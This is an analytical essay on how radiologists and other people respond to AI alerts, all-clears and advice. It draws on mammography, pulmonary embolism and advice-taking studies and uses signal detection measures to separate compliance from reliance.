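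Patient Care Online reported on a study of an older kind of software that marks mammograms. Of the cancers the software didn't mark, radiologists found 37.4% without its help and 30.1% with it, a loss of about 7 percentage points. Without the software, they found 63.2% of all cancers that appeared within a year, and comparing that figure with the 30.1% would make the loss look like 33 points. The rest of that gap arose because the cancers the software missed were also hard for the radiologists to find.

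If everyone misses a problem, an evaluation may not count it. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 brain scans. Two radiologists and three AI systems all called 3,517 of them negative, and only the other 385 went to adjudication, which confirmed 176 bleeds. If 1% of the unanimous negatives contained a bleed, there would be about 35 more, and a reader who found 90% of the confirmed bleeds would have found 75% of all the bleeds.

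### What an evaluation has to report

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team's accuracy can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. To separate compliance from reliance, an evaluation has to report how people responded to flagged and unflagged cases, separating those with a real problem from those without one. It also needs an unaided baseline for each of these four groups, preferably from the same people on the same cases. An overall baseline is misleading when people and the AI make errors on the same cases.

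Taib and colleagues had ten readers judge the same 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, and reported the results for the AI's misses and false alarms separately. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Interpreting such a result also requires the real base rate. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so 40 of the 60 cases had cancer, including 14 of the 20 that the AI had passed as clear. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe assumes a cancer rate of about 0.4% for North American screening. At that rate, an AI that marked 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy scans would miss about 8 cancers in 10,000 women. If readers' sensitivity on those 8 fell as far as it did in the study, they would overlook two or three more than they would alone. This estimate is uncertain because,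 as Wolfe notes, people miss more when disease is rarer, so readers' unaided sensitivity of 71% may not hold in a clinic either.

An evaluation should also state the AI's version and which silent cases it left unchecked. A monitor's misses will stay unknown unless someone examines a random sample of the actions it didn't flag. If all 1,000 actions in a sample were harmless, the true share of harmful ones among the unflagged actions could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

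## Studies of people working with AI flags and advice

*Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) found that software that marks mammograms could make people miss the cancers it left unmarked. The study compared readers who saw the software's marks with others who judged the same mammograms without them. Readers with the software found fewer of the cancers it had missed than the others did. The two groups were different people, though, so a difference in skill could explain some of the gap.

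Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same ten readers with and without AI. The readers worked for the NHS breast screening programme in Britain and had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 without the AI but only five or six with it, a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

### Fewer recalls after false marks too

The study also included 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. The median reader correctly cleared three of them alone and five or six with the AI, a rise in median specificity from 21% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. If readers had complied with the marks, they would have recalled more of these women for tests.

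Readers therefore became less inclined to recall women both when the AI had missed a cancer (by about 0.8 z units) and when it had given a false alarm (by about 0.5). All ten readers did the round with AI second, so a general reluctance to recall anyone in that round could explain much of both changes. In that case, some of the fall in sensitivity might not be due to the AI's silence.

The marks might also have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, the AI marked three regions and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. A low score may have persuaded them that a marked region was harmless, or the lack of a mark may have reassured them about a spot elsewhere in the image.

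Readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to separate these explanations, because general reluctance would lower it and compliance would raise it.

The readers' eye movements suggest that attention played some part. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, and their fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds against 0.56), so they spent about 10% less time fixating. That seems too little to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so readers probably also looked at some tumours and decided against a recall. But these figures are averages, and in a few cases a reader may never have looked at the right spot.

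Other eye-tracking studies differ on whether marks narrow the search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Diagnostic Imaging reports no difference in sensitivity or specificity. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers also looked longer at marked spots, but they took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. Readers can look longer at marked areas without neglecting the others, at least if they have time to spare.

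Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors choose thresholds that minimize misses, since readers may dismiss false marks, but they also recommend against adding more marks. Their readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Moving the threshold can't reduce misses without adding marks, so a vendor would need an AI with better sensitivity (d').

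### When the AI gives an opinion on every mammogram

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after seeing the opinion of a first reader, either the AI or another radiologist.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity, final decision |
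|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers reduced the AI's false alarms by more than a quarter but its misses by only a tenth. When the first reader was a radiologist, they reduced the misses by about 40%. We would expect this if people examined the AI's positive readings carefully and relied on its negative ones.

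The AI's misses may also have been harder for people to see than another radiologist's misses. These are net changes, so a second reader who caught ten cancers the first reader had missed and wrongly cleared eight the first reader had flagged would look the same as one who caught two and cleared none. By the study's estimate, pairs with an AI first reader would recall 208 in 1,000 women in ordinary screening, where about 0.6% have cancer, compared with 168 for two radiologists. At the sensitivities in the table, the pairs with an AI would also find slightly fewer cancers.

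Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment with suggested BI-RADS categories, but their results combine two kinds of error. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
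|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The percentages show that the radiologists depended heavily on the suggestions and that experience protected them somewhat. But the percentages combine suggestions that were too high with ones that were too low, so we can't tell whether experience protected them more against false alerts or false reassurance.

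### Clot warnings in daily hospital use

Test sets contain far more AI errors than a clinic does, so studies of radiologists' ordinary work are useful. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking arteries in the lungs. Their records cover about 62,900 scans from the period when a large American hospital system used the AI. Flagged scans moved to the top of the queue with an orange alert, and the others stayed in place with a grey indicator.

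Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results (98% if each scan, rather than each radiologist, counts equally). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative assessments more readily than its positive ones.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because clots are uncommon. Suppose that 10% of scans show a clot, and that the AI and the radiologist each find 90% of the clots. Suppose also that the AI wrongly flags 1.8% of the clear scans and the radiologist wrongly reports a clot on 1.2% of them. These assumptions roughly reproduce how often each gave a positive answer in the study. If their errors were unrelated and the radiologist never saw the AI's output, she would still agree with it on 76% of the scans it flagged and 98% of those it didn't. So most of the gap between the study's two agreement rates could exist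 without any compliance or reliance.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year after it arrived and 12% by the second. Throughout, they diagnosed clots in 2–3% of the scans that the AI had passed as clear. Compliance may have risen while reliance stayed the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, started deferring to the AI without good reason, or wanted to avoid liability for ignoring it.

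An increase in reliance would be hard to see in these data. In the example, a radiologist working independently disagrees with the AI on 2.2% of the scans it does not flag. If she began to miss half of the clots she used to catch in those scans, the figure would fall only to 1.7%. Over roughly 56,000 unflagged scans, that difference would be about 280 missed clots. The overall rate of diagnosis barely changed after the AI was introduced (10.1% before and 10.3% after), but extra clots found through flags could offset clots missed in unflagged scans.

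Agreement rates also don't show how people reach their decisions. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image attached to an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% in both the group that did so for 8% of alerts and the group that did so for 45%. The 8% group may have dismissed flags without much thought, while the 45% group may have rejected them after a close look.

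The results showed no clear effect of fatigue. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during the day and 15.4% at night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI raised no flag, they disagreed with it about as often at night as during the day.

The study had no independent check of which scans really showed a clot, so we can't tell whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Repeat scans provide only weak evidence. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. But treatment may have dissolved some clots by then, and only 3.8% of patients had a second scan.

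### Showing the AI's answer only after a disagreement

A hospital can prevent an AI's silence from influencing the first reading by hiding the AI's output until the readers have decided. The screening programme in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* did this. Two people first read each mammogram in the usual way, without the AI's results. They saw the results only if the AI had flagged a woman they had decided not to recall.

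This happened in 1,345 cases, and after another look the readers recalled 55 of the women (4.1%). Most of these extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Double reading had already removed most of the cases in which a flag would have been right, so the low rate of acceptance would be a failure of compliance only if the readers had dismissed flags that correctly marked cancers.

The study also used the AI's outputs to simulate other workflows. The simulations combine those outputs with opinions that readers formed without seeing them, so they can't show how the same readers would behave if the AI's marks were on the screen from the start.

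Mass General Brigham's trial registration *Project 3 Example* describes a laboratory version of this arrangement that helps explain when it works. Observers decide whether an array of coloured shapes is "bad" or "not bad", as a stand-in for deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. The observer answers first. A simulated AI with a d' of 2.2 and a slightly conservative threshold (c = 0.5) judges the same array and comments only if it disagrees. The observer can then keep or change the answer.

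In earlier experiments with this task, people did better with the AI than alone when half of the arrays were bad, but worse when only 10% were. The registered experiment planned to test 12 observers at four base rates, from 10% to 90%. The researchers predicted that the AI would be less useful at low base rates because the positive predictive value (PPV) of its comments would be low. The registry lists the experiment as completed but gives only the plan.

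That prediction holds for only one of the AI's two possible comments. The table shows how often each comment would be right if the observer had a d' of 2, a neutral criterion, and errors unrelated to the AI's.

| Observer's first answer | AI's comment | AI right, 10% of arrays bad | AI right, 50% of arrays bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad | "Bad" | 22% | 71% |
| Bad | "Not bad" | 85% | 39% |

When bad arrays are rare, an observer should usually ignore an AI comment that she missed one and usually accept a comment that she raised a false alarm. When half of the arrays are bad, she should do the reverse. She would do better still by also considering how sure she was. An observer who responded the same way to both comments could easily do worse with the AI than alone, although an ideal observer never would.

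In this design, the AI responds only when it disagrees with the observer, so she can infer from its silence that it gave the same answer as she did, whether that was "bad" or "not bad". She thus knows the AI's answer on every trial, and researchers could calculate compliance and reliance by sorting the trials by that answer.

### Separate judgments or advice?

An organization can go further and never show people the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

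The researchers used ten existing datasets, with about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. They worked out what the procedure would have produced from the answers people gave without AI, then compared this with how people did when they saw the AI's advice. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and growths in the bowel. The others covered fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

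Separate judgments were more accurate on average in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In one dataset, on beer reviews, the advantage was too small to matter.

The difference comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which were about a third of the total. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the other figures.

| How the disagreement ends | AI's answer wins when it is right (21% of all cases) | Person's answer wins when the AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | Final answer right |
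|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| The AI's answer always wins | 100% | 0% | 62% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from the AI's errors but also meant they missed many of its correct answers. The second person did better, but on these averages no better than always taking the AI's answer. The comparison with advice is also uneven, because separate judgments used 1.2 to 1.5 people per case and advice used one. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra labor and suggest keeping experts for the disagreements.

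Always taking the AI's answer would work badly in some of the datasets and very well in others. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Write p for a person's accuracy and q for the AI's. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of separate judgments is

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. These figures give about 69%, 18 percentage points lower than the AI alone. Having a second person who is nearly guessing settle disagreements loses most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy.

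Professional radiologists also underuse AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, although background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they counted shared evidence twice. Advising them to follow the AI more would correct the underweighting, but by itself it could make the double counting worse.

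### Scoring the acceptance of advice

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to explain why people gained so little from advice, but they defined hits and false alarms differently than alarm research does. In their analysis, the signal is the AI being right, so accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. They counted only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's.

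The overall rates of 34% and 20% give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, though the values differ a good deal between datasets. The low d' means people could hardly tell the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice, and the positive c means they were reluctant to accept either. Explanations from the AI didn't consistently help with either problem across 16 further comparisons.

Some of these rates are estimates. In four of the datasets, separate groups worked with and without advice, so nobody could observe a person changing their mind. The researchers inferred how often people accepted advice from the difference between the groups.

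AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that nurses who assessed patients with the help of AI predictions did not reliably recognize when the predictions were right or wrong, and that this was not due to a lack of effort.

Neither this d' nor this c measures compliance or reliance, because both mix responses to flags with responses to all-clears. In the invented example below, two people overrule an AI in opposite ways. Each gets equal numbers of flags and all-clears that contradict her first answer, and half of the flags and half of the all-clears are correct.

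| Advice accepted | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong flags | 40% | 10% |
| Correct all-clears | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong all-clears | 10% | 40% |
| All correct advice (hits) | 40% | 40% |
| All wrong advice (false alarms) | 25% | 25% |

The first person readily acts on flags but seldom accepts an all-clear, and the second does the opposite. They have the same d' and c under this scoring, but in cancer screening with AI, the first would cause more unnecessary tests and the second would miss more tumours.

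Berger and colleagues report separately how well people did on cases with and without a signal. In all ten datasets, separate judgments caught a larger share of the signals than advice did, but they correctly rejected more of the cases without a signal in only five. People who saw advice therefore tended to miss signals. They could have rejected correct flags or accepted wrong all-clears, and the combined scores don't show which. The same uncertainty applies outside medicine. In the data on offenders, for example, we can't tell whether people were more willing to accept predictions that an offender would be arrested again or predictions that he wouldn't.

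### An unsure fact-checker

A 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues shows how much can depend on what counts as an alert. People judged 40 political news headlines, half of them false, with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. The model correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines as false. It also labeled 20% of the true headlines as false and gave an uncertain verdict on another 65% of them.

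Berger and colleagues, like the original researchers, counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The model was then right about 52% of the headlines, hardly better than a coin. But suppose we treat the model as an alarm for false headlines, so that only the word "false" is an alert:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "false" | 18 | 4 |
| Model says anything else | 2 | 16 |

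The alarm has a d' of 2.1, a PPV of .82 and an NPV of .89. When the model's fact-check expressed uncertainty, the headline was nearly always true. A reader who knew this could have used the fact-checks to judge 34 of the 40 headlines correctly without any political knowledge.

DeVerna and colleagues concluded that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A reader who lost confidence in a true headline after the model answered "unsure" was responding naturally, because the word sounds like a reason for doubt. People would have to see a record of the model's answers to learn that it wasn't one. The scoring of advice is also confusing. If a reader believed a true headline after an "unsure", she was counted as having rejected wrong advice, although the model had not advised her to disbelieve it.

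### A less accurate AI with better confidence

Showing people an AI's confidence in each answer might help them if they can't tell good advice from bad. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a mathematical model and an experiment to find out when an AI's confidence matters more than its accuracy.

They measure how informative the confidence ratings are by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 if the ratings are uninformative and 1 if they separate right from wrong perfectly. It doesn't measure whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. For example, an AI that rates all its correct answers at 60 and all its wrong ones at 50 has an AUC of 1.

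In the model, the person knows how likely she is to be right and how likely the AI is to be right at each level of its confidence. She takes the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than hers. If the AI's confidence helps distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, she can use the good ones and replace many of the bad ones with her own. Such an AI can be more useful than one that is right more often but equally confident in everything. If she is no better than chance, she should always take the AI's answer, and only its accuracy matters.

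The experiment tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence rating on the same scale, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. The last column of the table applies Li and Steyvers' formula to a person who is equally sure on every trial and right 55% of the time, which was the average accuracy before advice.

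| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

An AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had less informative confidence. It did not help more than a fourth AI whose confidence was equally informative.

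The participants in this study clearly used the AI's confidence ratings, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants gained almost nothing from the numbers that came with their aid's answers. One possible reason is that people in this study had just rated their own confidence on the same scale, so they only had to compare two numbers. The AI was also wrong at least a third of the time, which gave them more reason to look at its rating than they would have had with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

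A choice between four colours has no signal or noise, so the experiment can't show whether informative confidence would change compliance and reliance equally. Many AI systems also show no confidence rating when they stay silent. A developer might learn to ignore an AI code reviewer's low-confidence comments, but no rating would help her decide which uncommented code to check.

An AUC of 0.99 is also unusually high. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of existing language models and found that the AUC varied widely. On a test of reading comprehension, the AUC tended to be higher in the more accurate models (r = .84), so a designer can often choose a model that is better in both respects. Exceptions included three versions of Llama that had low accuracy but a high AUC.
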